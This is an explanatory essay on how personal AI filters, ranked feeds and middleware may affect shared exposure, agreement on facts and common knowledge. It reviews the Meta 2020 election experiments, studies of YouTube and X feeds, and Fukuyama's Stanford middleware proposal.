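# Personal AI filters and the fragmentation of shared information

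## What a personal AI filter is and what people can have in common

A personal AI filter is an AI system that selects, ranks, summarises or rewrites information for one user, according to that user's wishes or profile. Email programs and social media feeds have long done some of this. Assistants built on large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can do all of it at once and on almost any subject. Since the mid-1990s, writers on technology and democracy have argued about what would happen to a society in which everyone had such a filter, especially how much its members would still have in common.

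Suppose a nurse in Leeds reads a printed local paper the morning after the city council votes to close three libraries. Editors have chosen the stories, their order and their wording, and every reader gets the same paper. On her way to the weather page she sees the library headline, which she would never have looked for. She also knows, without thinking about it, that her neighbour's copy has the same headline.

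If she opens a social media app instead, software has ranked the posts by what it predicts she will respond to. She might learn about the library vote from a friend's angry post, or posts about it might be so far down that she never reaches them. Her neighbour's feed is in a different order, but everyone who sees a given post sees the same words.

Now suppose she asks an assistant for five minutes of news with no crime in it. It writes a few paragraphs that nobody else will read, summarizing articles she will probably not open. If the assistant has a memory (a record of facts about her from earlier conversations), the reply may begin with hospital pay and cover the libraries only because she once mentioned her children.

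Selection determines whether a story reaches a reader at all, and ranking has nearly the same effect on anyone who stops after ten items. A summary keeps some parts of a story and drops others, so two people can start from the same article and learn different parts of it. Rewriting can also change the emphasis, tone or political slant of what remains. Two people can still argue about the same article if their software only selects and ranks, but they may have no common text once it rewrites.

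A filter's effects also depend a good deal on who sets its aim. A platform usually sets it with revenue in mind. A third party can set it through middleware, as some have proposed. Middleware is outside software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks or moderates content as each user chooses. The user can also set the aim herself, for example by typing "no crime". This gives her real but partial control, because the company that trained the assistant has already decided how it handles everything her instruction doesn't cover.

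Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and Google Research, write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models already curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. They expect later assistants to recall a user's history over long periods and to anticipate needs the user hasn't yet expressed. The forecast comes from people whose employer builds such assistants, but it does describe where developers are putting their effort.

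### The Daily Me and its critics

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of MIT's Media Lab, described a personal news filter in his book *Being Digital* (1995), before the technology existed. Elon University keeps the passages in a database of early predictions about the internet. He imagined an "interface agent" that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and put together a summary for its owner, like a newspaper with one reader. He called the fully personalised paper the Daily Me. In another passage in the database, the reader has a knob that turns personalisation up or down, and a slider running from the political left to the right that modifies stories about public affairs. The idea therefore already included rewriting the news as well as selecting it.

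Negroponte did not expect people to want the Daily Me all the time. On a Sunday afternoon, they might prefer the Daily Us, full of things they did not know they were interested in. He also thought that filters would at first work from headers, the labels attached to a story, and that agents able to read whole stories, as language models now do, were far off.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, warned against the Daily Me in his book *Republic.com* (2001) and, more briefly, in his essay *Democracy and the Internet* (2001). He argues that a mixed society needs more than the absence of censorship. People should also come across material they would not have chosen, and most citizens should have a range of experiences in common. Newspapers and broadcasters with a general audience provided both without much effort. For example, a viewer whose favourite programme had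 ended would catch the start of another. Sunstein compares these outlets to streets and parks, which American law keeps open to speakers, so that passers-by come across protests they did not seek out.

Part of Sunstein's case is about group psychology. Like-minded people who talk mostly to one another tend to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. The part most relevant to shared information is, in his words, "a simple matter of numbers". When America had three television networks, the lead story on the evening news was a reference point for many millions of people, and as choices multiply there will be fewer such points. Sunstein did not want everyone to watch the same thing, and he granted that discussion among like-minded people had fed the antislavery movement as well as hate groups.

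In *Shaking Hands*, a reply to Sunstein, Schudson agreed that choice over media is a mixed blessing but thought Sunstein's worry exaggerated. He pointed out that people also share experiences in everyday life, and that these may even be growing. This is a good answer if the concern is fellow-feeling, but a weaker one for events like a council vote, which hardly anyone witnesses and most people can learn about only through media.

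Sunstein wrote mainly about people who choose their own isolation. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser wrote about personalisation that nobody asks for. Search engines and feeds use a person's past behaviour to guess what she will want next, and the better they guess, the more advertising the company can sell. *Cause for Concern*, an extract from the book, describes three ways in which this is new. Each person is alone in a filter bubble, whereas a cable channel about golf has other viewers. The bubble is also invisible, because the company does not disclose who it thinks the user is. Finally, the user never chose to enter it.

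"Filter bubble" has come to mean a narrowed range of information that results from automatic personalisation and that the user may not notice. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whether by choice or by design, and it can include many people. A personal AI filter that follows written instructions addresses two of Pariser's complaints about filter bubbles, that they are invisible and that users don't choose them, because the user chose the filter and can read the instructions she gave it. A filter that works from a stored profile is still invisible. Personal filters also leave each user alone with her own selection of information, which was Pariser's first complaint. Some people now predict an extreme form of this isolation, in which each person lives in a private information world.

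### When better search divides people

None of this shows that better filters must pull people apart. Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, then both at MIT's Sloan School, built a formal model to find out when they would. In the model of Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, each person has a knowledge profile, a list of how much he or she knows about each topic. The similarity of two people is the cosine of the angle between their profiles:

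similarity = (Pᵢ · Pⱼ) / (‖Pᵢ‖ ‖Pⱼ‖)

The first measure is 1 when two people know the same mixture of things and 0 when their knowledge does not overlap. The second, the index of balkanisation, runs from 0, when everyone belongs to every topic community, to 1, when the communities have no members in common.

If attention were unlimited, connecting everybody would integrate them completely. But each person can keep up only a limited number of connections, so they have to choose. In one worked example, twelve people are divided equally among three topics. At first they can reach only those who live nearby. Neighbours have mixed interests, so knowledge spreads between topics, and average similarity is 0.77 with an index of 0.35. When they gain access to everyone, each person connects with others who share their topic. Similarity drops to 0.27 and the index rises to 1. The 0.27 is the share of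 pairs, 18 out of 66, who started with the same topic.

A weaker preference for one's own type divides people less. With worldwide access held fixed, people who did not care whom they met had an average similarity of 0.69. This fell to 0.44 when each person reserved one of two connections for someone of the same type, and to 0.25 when they reserved both. Extra capacity did not change the division between groups if people used it inside their own community. Tastes can also narrow as people follow them, as when a person who likes wine ends up reading only about fine burgundies.

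Filters divide people if they want a narrower mix of information than their surroundings would otherwise have given them, and bring them together if they want a broader one. The published version, Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's *Global village or cyber-balkans* (2005), allows for both outcomes. This is theory worked out on invented populations, and it measures what people know rather than whether they agree. But it shows that anyone who expects personal AI filters to fragment the public is guessing both what users will ask for and what they would have seen without the filter. For many people, that alternative is now a ranked feed rather than a town newspaper.

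### Three senses of common ground

"Having information in common" can mean at least three things, and a filter can damage one without affecting the others. Shared exposure is the information that two or more people have both encountered. Agreement on basic facts means that people believe the same basic facts, even if they learned them from different sources. Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Here, "common ground" covers all three.

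Shared exposure is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose 1,000 stories appear in a day and two filters each pick 20 of them at random. A given story has a 2% chance of getting into each selection, so a 0.04% chance of getting into both, and over 1,000 stories the expected overlap is

20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 stories.

About two such pairs of readers in three would have no story in common at all. Now let both filters reserve five places for the same five stories and fill the other fifteen at random from the remaining 995. The expected overlap becomes

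5 + (15 × 15 / 995) ≈ 5.2 stories.

Reserving the five stories takes up a quarter of each reader's selection. The gain is even larger in a group, because random picking gives three people an expected 0.008 stories that all three have seen, while the five reserved stories reach everyone, however many readers there are. Sunstein's essay proposes something similar, a "public sidewalk" of links to serious issues on the most popular websites.

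Real filters do not pick at random. If two filters draw on the same 100 popular stories, their expected overlap is 4 stories without any reserved places, and if their owners have no interests in common, it is zero.

People can agree on basic facts even if they see very little of the same material. A hundred differently worded briefings on inflation can all contain the same correct figure. People can also disagree about facts after seeing exactly the same material, as when two people watch one debate and disagree about who told the truth. Sunstein's later books also took up this sense of common ground. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Internet and Engaged Citizenship* describes his fear that partisan blogs would rob civil society of a "shared baseline of social facts". To protect that baseline, a filter has to be accurate, and it can be accurate while still tailoring a great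 deal.

Common knowledge is more fragile. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates it with a class in which each student has heard privately that the instructor will be late. All of them know it, yet each may think she is the only one. When one student says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but now everybody knows that everybody knows, everybody knows that too, and so on.

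If every assistant in Leeds privately delivers the same story to its user, the city is in the same position as the class before anyone spoke. The nurse and her neighbour both know about the library vote, but she has seen only her own briefing and can't tell whether her neighbour's mentioned it. Even if she guesses that most people got the story, she can't tell whether they guess the same about her. This matters whenever people will act only if others do. Suppose 500 residents would each protest at the town hall, provided that several hundred others came. If each of them is told privately, they may all stay at home, while a front page they all know the others have seen can bring them out. The political scientist Michael Chwe (2015) similarly argues in *Mark Zuckerberg wants people to understand common knowledge* that before deciding to go to a rally, a person needs to know that others know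 about it.

Chwe also reports a field test by Eric Arias, who worked with UNESCO's Mexican office to measure the effects of an audio soap opera against domestic violence in a rural community in Oaxaca. People who heard it at home on a CD player showed no significant change in attitude, but attitudes shifted when the same programme came over the village loudspeaker or was played at a community meeting. Common knowledge may not account for the whole difference, because listeners at a public event can also talk about the programme afterwards.

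*The problem with common knowledge*, a review of a book by Steven Pinker, gives a less clear-cut example, Joe Biden's 2024 presidential debate. Polls suggest that most voters already thought Biden unfit and that the debate changed few minds. Pinker thinks the debate ended Biden's campaign because everyone knew that everyone else was watching.

People may never attain strict common knowledge, which requires endless levels of knowing what others know, and the encyclopedia describes weaker versions that philosophers and economists use instead. For a protest, reasonable confidence about what others have heard is probably enough. An assistant could provide some of that confidence by marking the items that went to everybody, if everybody got the same mark and believed it.

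### How many people get news from assistants now

The Reuters Institute (2026), a research centre at the University of Oxford, bases its yearly *Digital News Report* on a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In the 2026 edition, social media and video networks led for the first time, with 54% using them for news, compared with 52% for television and 51% for the websites and apps of news organisations (The Online Citizen, *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low*, 2026).

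Chatbots are a much less common news source, but their use is growing. The Reuters Institute's chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) finds that 10% use one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is also above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%), apparently because people in these groups follow the news more closely. However, use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026*.

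Summarising and rewriting are already ordinary uses of chatbots for news. Among people who use them for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 34% want summaries, 30% want the news made easier to understand and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about it, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original article. That is a little under half of the 9% who use chatbots for news in those markets, and people tend to overstate such habits.

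The 10% figure is an imperfect measure of personal AI filters. It leaves out AI summaries in search results, and it includes people whose chatbot has no profile of them and gives them much the same answer as anyone else. More than five times as many people still get news from social and video networks as from stand-alone chatbots.

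## The Facebook and Instagram experiments of the 2020 US election

For years nobody outside the platforms could properly test Pariser's claim that automatic personalisation narrows what people see, because outsiders could neither see what was in each person's feed nor change it. In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let a group of academics do both. Together they altered the feeds of thousands of consenting American adults around the presidential election and surveyed them before and after it. The experiments changed what people saw considerably but had almost no effect on their political attitudes.

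### Who controlled the research

Two professors, Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The lead academics had the final say on the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta, and could publish whatever they found, according to Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. They also preregistered the studies, which means that before they had the data, they filed a plan that fixed which outcomes they would test and how. This makes it hard to search for a convenient result afterwards.

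Meta's own researchers still helped choose the questions and methods, and the company ran the systems that changed the feeds. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who evaluated the collaboration from outside, called the studies rigorous and transparent. But Iyer reports that he also said Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence.

### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

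Nyhan and colleagues first measured how one-sided feeds were. A Facebook classifier gave each adult user in the United States a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and gave each page or group the average score of its audience. A source was like-minded if it leaned the same way as the user and cross-cutting if it leaned the other way. Sources between 0.4 and 0.6 counted as neither.

The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users (20.6%) got more than three quarters from like-minded sources, and slightly more (23.1%) got less than a quarter. Feeds leaned towards the user's own side, but most users were far from cut off from other sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed, and news only 6.7%.

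The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 with 23,377 users. For a random half of them, the researchers lowered the ranking of all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups, including family photos as well as political posts. Participants did not know which half they were in. People in the control group saw an average of 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while those in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources.

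| Share of posts seen | Control group | Treatment group |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Cross-cutting sources | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Sources with no clear political lean filled more of the freed space than sources from the other side did. People in the treatment group also saw slightly less uncivil content (2.81% of posts, against 3.15%) and less content from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation (0.55%, against 0.76%).

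The researchers then compared the two groups on eight preregistered measures. One was affective polarisation, which is dislike of people in the opposing political camp, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Others covered how extreme people's ideology was, their views on issues and candidates, and their belief in false claims. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the eight. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 moves someone from the middle of the population only to about the 55th percentile.

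The least precise estimate was an increase of 0.056 in the partisan consistency of vote choice and views of the candidates, whereas one would expect a decrease if like-minded posts were driving people apart. Nyhan and colleagues also estimated 272 effects for subgroups, such as people with strong ideologies or little digital literacy, and none was significant.

### Feeds in order of time

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts at the top, over the same three months. The control group kept the ranked feed.

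People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the two platforms and liked, shared and commented less. According to Iyer's summary, they spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2.2 extra hours over the study period) and 20% more on YouTube (about 5.6 hours). On Facebook, the share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, and the share from sources on the other political side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%. Removing the ranking gave people a larger share of posts from friends and pages in the political middle.

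Uncivil content on Facebook fell by almost half, while content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds. The two groups still did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political participation, and their knowledge of the election and the news was similar.

Other experiments in the project had similar results. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, which cut the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5%. Polarisation did not change, though participants seemed to know less about the news. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports no detectable effect from removing political adverts. Most recently, in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) cut by about 70% the content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation.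 They found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had been seeing a lot of this content.

### What these null results leave open

These null results are precise enough to count against a simple version of the filter-bubble claim, in which a feed full of agreeable posts keeps its reader polarised and a more mixed feed would reduce that polarisation within weeks. They are weaker evidence against several other versions.

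The treatment affected few political posts. If the median user's 6.9% share of political posts applied to the average participant's 267 daily posts, she would see about 18 political posts a day, and the treatment would replace roughly three like-minded ones. It did not change what participants saw on television, heard from friends or read on other websites. Nyhan and colleagues also make this point, and add that persuasion is hard at any time and perhaps hardest during a bitter election.

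Three months is also short compared with the years most participants had spent on Facebook. If a feed forms someone's views early on, changing it later may not undo them. Nyhan and colleagues found no difference between newer and older users, which is some evidence against this, but they did not study people who were just joining. For ethical reasons, they tested only a reduction in like-minded content. An increase might polarise people more than a reduction depolarises them.

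Each experiment changed the feeds of a few people while everyone else's stayed the same, and this is the hardest limitation to get around. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the United States, and about one in 20,000 of them had the feed with fewer like-minded posts. If ranked feeds reward anger, and politicians and journalists learn to write angrier posts as a result, everyone would read those posts and hear about them at work, however their own feeds were ordered. This would affect the treatment and control groups alike, so comparing them would not reveal the effect. Iyer notes that the problem also arises more directly, because people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends whose own feeds were ranked.

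*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials are well suited to measuring individual outcomes but poorly suited to measuring outcomes such as the polarisation of a society, which depend on how people affect one another. This seems right, and it means that these experiments could not have found society-wide effects, but it does not show that such effects exist.

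Some critics also question the experiments' survey measures. A critique in Tech Policy Press cites an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general survey measures of well-being either. The company's researchers concluded that they should ask about specific experiences instead. The feeds have changed since 2020 as well. The political scientist Kevin Munger observes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram, under pressure from TikTok, moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so the Instagram results were out of date by the time they were published.

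The researchers measured what people believed and whom they disliked, and tested their knowledge of the election and the news, which comes close to measuring agreement on basic facts. They did not measure how many stories any two participants had both seen, or whether people knew what others had seen, though both are also part of common ground. A feed could reduce both without changing any of the eight attitude scores.

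### The emergency measures

During the experiments, Meta was also changing the ordinary feed. Fearing unrest over the election result, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, some of which made untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that this undermines one of the main findings of Guess and colleagues. The control group's ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (the same gap as the rise of two thirds, but with the chronological feed as the baseline). Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an algorithm that Meta was altering during the study. Their paper did not report the measures, so a reader could conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

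Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to more than a thousand news sites. The share of views that went to untrustworthy sites fell by about 24% from 3 November 2020 to early March 2021, a period that included a little over half of the experiment's 91 days. They conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of the gap. They acknowledge that their estimate is rough. They used outside ratings of news sites, while Guess and colleagues counted sources that had been reported at least twice. The exact dates and effects of most of the measures are also not public.

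*Science*, which had published the original paper, printed this criticism as a letter. According to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors also wrote an editorial to make the caveat more prominent. Guess and colleagues could reply that their paper had warned that a comparison with a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair warning about other algorithms, but readers could not have learned from it that this one changed halfway through the experiment.

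The criticism is strongest on what the feeds contained. Bagchi and colleagues have no data on attitudes, so it is unknown whether switching away from Facebook's usual algorithm would have changed them. The criticism also matters less for the experiment on like-minded sources, because both groups had a ranked feed and were subject to Meta's emergency measures. That treatment might have had a larger effect under weaker measures, but the measures did not cause the difference between the groups.

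### What people are shown and what they choose

Pariser blamed the algorithm, but a feed can also be narrow because of the people and pages its owner follows. The Facebook experiment hints that users' own preferences matter, because showing the treatment group fewer like-minded posts did not reduce their interest in them. When people in that group saw a like-minded post, they were somewhat more likely than people in the control group to react to it or share it. They were also less likely to engage with any given cross-cutting post.

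Search engines make it easier to separate what people are shown from what they choose. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022; published in *Nature* in 2023), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked volunteers to install a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. This let them compare the links on the page (exposure) with the links people clicked (follows) and everything they visited on the web (overall engagement). According to Northeastern University, the final analysis of exposure used about 102,000 searches by 275 people in 2018 and 226,000 by 418 people in 2020.

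Each news site had a score from -1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The table gives the gap in average score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats, as reported in the 2022 version.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Results Google displayed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people clicked | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

In both years, the gap between the two camps was more than three times as large in what they visited as in what Google showed them. Unreliable news was rare, and about 12% of participants made 90% of the visits to it. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's ranking, lead them to partisan and unreliable news.

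People also choose what to type, and the wording of their searches explained part of the small gap in exposure, so some of the choosing happened before Google displayed anything. This strengthens the case for choice as an explanation, but it also means a system can look neutral while its results reflect the user's choices. Facebook, where people build their own networks, is more divided than search. Another of the 2020 studies, which Iyer summarises, followed political news among 208 million users and found that liberal and conservative audiences separated further at each step, from what people could have seen to what they did see to what they clicked or shared. Both ranking and choice contributed to this. Pages and groups, which people join for their content, were more segregated than friendships.

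### Recommendations on YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a copy of YouTube so they could control its recommendations. Across four experiments, 8,883 people watched real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, each person started with one video and then chose up to four more, each time from four suggestions. For some people, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the last video, while for the others, two took each side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

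The slanted suggestions changed what people watched. Liberals who got them chose a share of liberal videos 6 percentage points higher than liberals who got balanced suggestions, and conservatives shifted towards their own side by 12 points. Opinions mostly did not change. The exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where some groups' opinions moved by 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos, to imitate the "rabbit hole" of popular accounts, and again found no substantial polarising effect.

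People chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, so in this experiment, changing the recommended videos affected viewing at least as much as people's preferences did. On the real YouTube, though, a person who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than people typically do, according to Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of another study, who is quoted in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024).

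Twenty-three minutes is long for a persuasion experiment, since Liu and colleagues found a median length of 101 seconds in comparable ones, but it is very short for a media habit. They say they cannot rule out effects over months or years, or on a small number of susceptible people.

### Turning X's algorithm on

The clearest disagreement with the 2020 results comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, without X's cooperation. Some participants had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

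Turning it off did nothing detectable to political attitudes, as on Facebook and Instagram. Turning it on moved people to the right. Their policy priorities became more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations, and their views on the war in Ukraine more favourable to the Kremlin by 0.12. They also became more likely, by 0.08, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Affective polarisation and party identification did not change in either direction, which again matches the Meta studies. (An experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down within X's feed did change affective polarisation.)

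Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in the accounts people follow. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts and posts by political activists. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. People who turn the algorithm off after years of use still follow the accounts it helped them find. If the same thing happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments began too late to detect it.

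These results call for caution, because only 1,206 participants had been using the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways that the researchers could not measure. Republicans and independents account for most of the effect. Philine Widmer, a co-author, told PsyPost that the effects are small by the usual conventions, but that they appeared after only seven weeks and people have had algorithmic feeds for years. The effects are also about the smallest that the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out, so part of the disagreement may be about what counts as no effect. Still, a push in one direction could move a whole population's opinions without making people more hostile to each other, so it would not look like a filter bubble.

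### When the user holds the controls

The X result also makes it harder to separate the effect of ranking from people's own choices. The algorithm showed people certain accounts, and those who chose to follow them kept following them after the ranking was removed. A personal AI filter that works from someone's history would start from choices like these.

If people's own choices narrow what they see more than ranking does, giving them control won't necessarily broaden it. A filter trained on what Robertson's volunteers clicked would have given them a more partisan set of news sites than Google did. One trained on reactions in the Facebook experiment would probably have restored some of the like-minded posts the researchers had removed. Written instructions might work better, since a person who clicks on angry posts can still ask for fewer of them, but none of these experiments tested that.

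X offered its users only a crude choice between a chronological feed and a ranked one, but it made a large difference to how much news they saw. News organisations supplied about 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one. That difference may matter more for shared exposure than the political slant of what remained. Yet only 24% of the participants were using the chronological feed when they joined the study, while the rest were using the default ranked feed.

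## The Stanford proposal to let outside companies filter platform feeds

X let its users choose between two feeds, but it designed both. In 2020 a working group at Stanford University proposed letting people choose an outside organization, such as a newspaper, a church or a small software firm, to rank or label what they see on Facebook. This is the best-known version of middleware. The group mainly wanted to reduce the platforms' power, and its leader accepted some fragmentation as a consequence.

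### A loaded weapon on the table

The *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*, from the Stanford Program on Democracy and the Internet, came out in November 2020. The group, led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, compared the political power of the big platforms to "a loaded weapon sitting on the table in front of us".

Fukuyama explained the comparison in an interview with ProMarket (2020). He said that someone who liked Twitter's decision to flag Donald Trump's posts about a stolen election might feel differently if a conservative media empire bought the company and started flagging the other side. He argued that a democracy should not have to rely on the good intentions of whoever owns a platform. Elon Musk bought Twitter two years later. *Improving Social Media with Middleware* (Zuckerman and Brickman, 2025) notes that Musk has since used his own account to amplify supporters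 of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party.

In *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy*, Fukuyama (2021) rejects four other remedies: breaking up the companies, regulating content, letting users move their data elsewhere, and privacy law. He told ProMarket that splitting Facebook and Google into a dozen companies would solve the problem but was not politically or legally feasible. Privacy law might even protect the two companies, because they already hold data that a new competitor could no longer collect. He thought Americans were too divided to agree on any content rules.

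Fukuyama proposed that platforms hand the curation of political material to competing outside companies, known as middleware companies, and that each user choose which ones to use. Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, imagines a YouTube feed curated by a group affiliated with Black Lives Matter, or a G-rated Facebook from Disney. Fukuyama did not expect such a market to appear by itself, so he wanted laws to make platforms share advertising revenue with the middleware companies and open their application programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which outside software requests data. A new federal agency would oversee the system.

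Others had earlier suggested parts of the scheme. The technology writer Mike Masnick argued in "Protocols, Not Platforms" (2019) that social media should run on open protocols, as email does, so that many companies could offer competing filters. That year the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram told a US Senate subcommittee that outside companies could take over the final ranking of a platform's content.

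### One post's route to the reader

Suppose the nurse in Leeds subscribes to a middleware service from her local newspaper, and her neighbour posts on Facebook that the council lied about the library budget. Facebook stores the post and checks it for content such as pornography and incitement. It then sends the post through its API to the newspaper's software, along with details such as who wrote it and how many people have reacted. The software compares the claim with the paper's own reporting and sends back an instruction, perhaps to label the post or move it up. Facebook's app then applies the instruction to the nurse's feed.

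In the mildest version, the provider only adds labels. NewsGuard, a browser plug-in that rates the credibility of news sites, already did something similar. At the other extreme, the platform becomes what Fukuyama called a "dumb pipe" that supplies posts, while the provider ranks them and designs the screen. He expected the platforms to fight this "tooth and nail", since it would undermine their whole business. But he feared that labels alone might change too little.

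In 2020 the group had no preferred version. By July 2021 it had decided that only the lighter kind was politically feasible, as Fukuyama (2021) reports in his reply to critics, also titled *The Future of Platform Power*. Platforms would still do the expensive work of removing pornography and violence, and middleware would filter what remained.

This retreat limits how much middleware could harm or help common ground. A labelling service works on posts the platform has already selected. If Facebook ranks the library post too low for the nurse to reach, the newspaper's label doesn't help her. The posts that she and her neighbour both see would still depend mostly on Facebook's ranking. The platform would also keep much of the power that worried the group. Fukuyama pointed out that users rarely notice when a platform takes down political posts, and he had not decided whether middleware companies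 should be able to block posts or only label them.

### Friends who never agreed

The *Journal of Democracy* published four responses to Fukuyama's essay in July 2021. The one by Keller, a former Google lawyer then at Stanford, was the friendliest and the most detailed about what could go wrong.

Keller asks what should happen when her cousin claims, in a comment on a private Facebook post, that covid vaccines are a hoax. She can let a middleware company see her own data, but her cousin may never have heard of the company. Fukuyama answered that the company should not see the comment. This protects the cousin, but it also prevents the company from labeling the claim. Keller estimates that a middleware company might miss content from more than 80% of Facebook users, while Facebook's own filter would still have access to everything. She bases the figure on a study in which the average user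 had 328 friends, only about 54 of whom had public statuses, and she warns that good data are scarce.

Letting users hand over their friends' data has a bad precedent. A personality quiz collected information on 87 million people through Facebook's API, and its developer passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Fukuyama conceded that he did not know how a provider could work within a circle of friends without everyone's permission.

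Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) offer a better answer in *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, a report from a symposium on how to put the Stanford idea into practice. Fukuyama and Keller both contributed to it. The platform would run the provider's software on its own servers instead of sending posts to the provider, so the provider would never see anyone's data. A small company also wouldn't have to pay to copy and store a whole platform's posts. But the platform would have to become something like a cloud computing business for its competitors, and Hogg and colleagues doubt that any would do so without a share of the profits or a legal duty.

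### The cost of reading the posts

When Keller wrote, Facebook had tens of thousands of people moderating posts in dozens of languages, as well as software that was expensive to develop. No small provider could match that. Keller suggests a shared database, so that when a risqué Brazilian song goes viral, only one company has to pay for a translation and the others can look it up. Each would still decide for itself what to do about the song. She warns that the database would also spread the big platforms' judgements, leaving everyone with much the same moderation as before.

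She also recalls that in the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned to let people filter the web with lists from groups they trusted. The plan failed because the groups never took part. Rating websites was hard and thankless, and the scheme gave them no way to earn money.

In his reply, Fukuyama leaves the most expensive moderation to the platforms. He wrote "We do not know" about whether artificial intelligence could help small companies with the rest. The platforms said that only they could do it, and he said in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) that nobody would find out until someone tried.

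Language models have since made much of this work cheap. They can translate a song and explain most slang, which are jobs Keller wanted providers to share. In the 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources, the average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day. AI companies charge by the token, which is a word fragment. If a model needs 200 tokens to read each post and a million tokens cost 50 cents, reading the whole feed would cost about 80 cents a month. That price is an assumption, and video would cost more, but a modest subscription could cover it.

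Replacing a platform's ranking is a much bigger job, because the provider has to choose from all the platform's posts. Hogg and colleagues estimate that X carries perhaps 500 million posts a day. At the same assumed price, reading them all would cost $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Providers could share that cost by building on a common index of posts, as Bluesky's design allows. Still, language models help the lighter kind of middleware most.

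They do nothing about the price of access. Block Party, a service for people facing harassment, let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or shared an abusive post. After Musk bought Twitter, he sharply raised the price of its API, and Block Party had to stop offering the feature even though it had paying customers. Zuckerman and Brickman therefore want a rule that large platforms keep an API open and charge no more than a reasonable multiple of what each request costs them.

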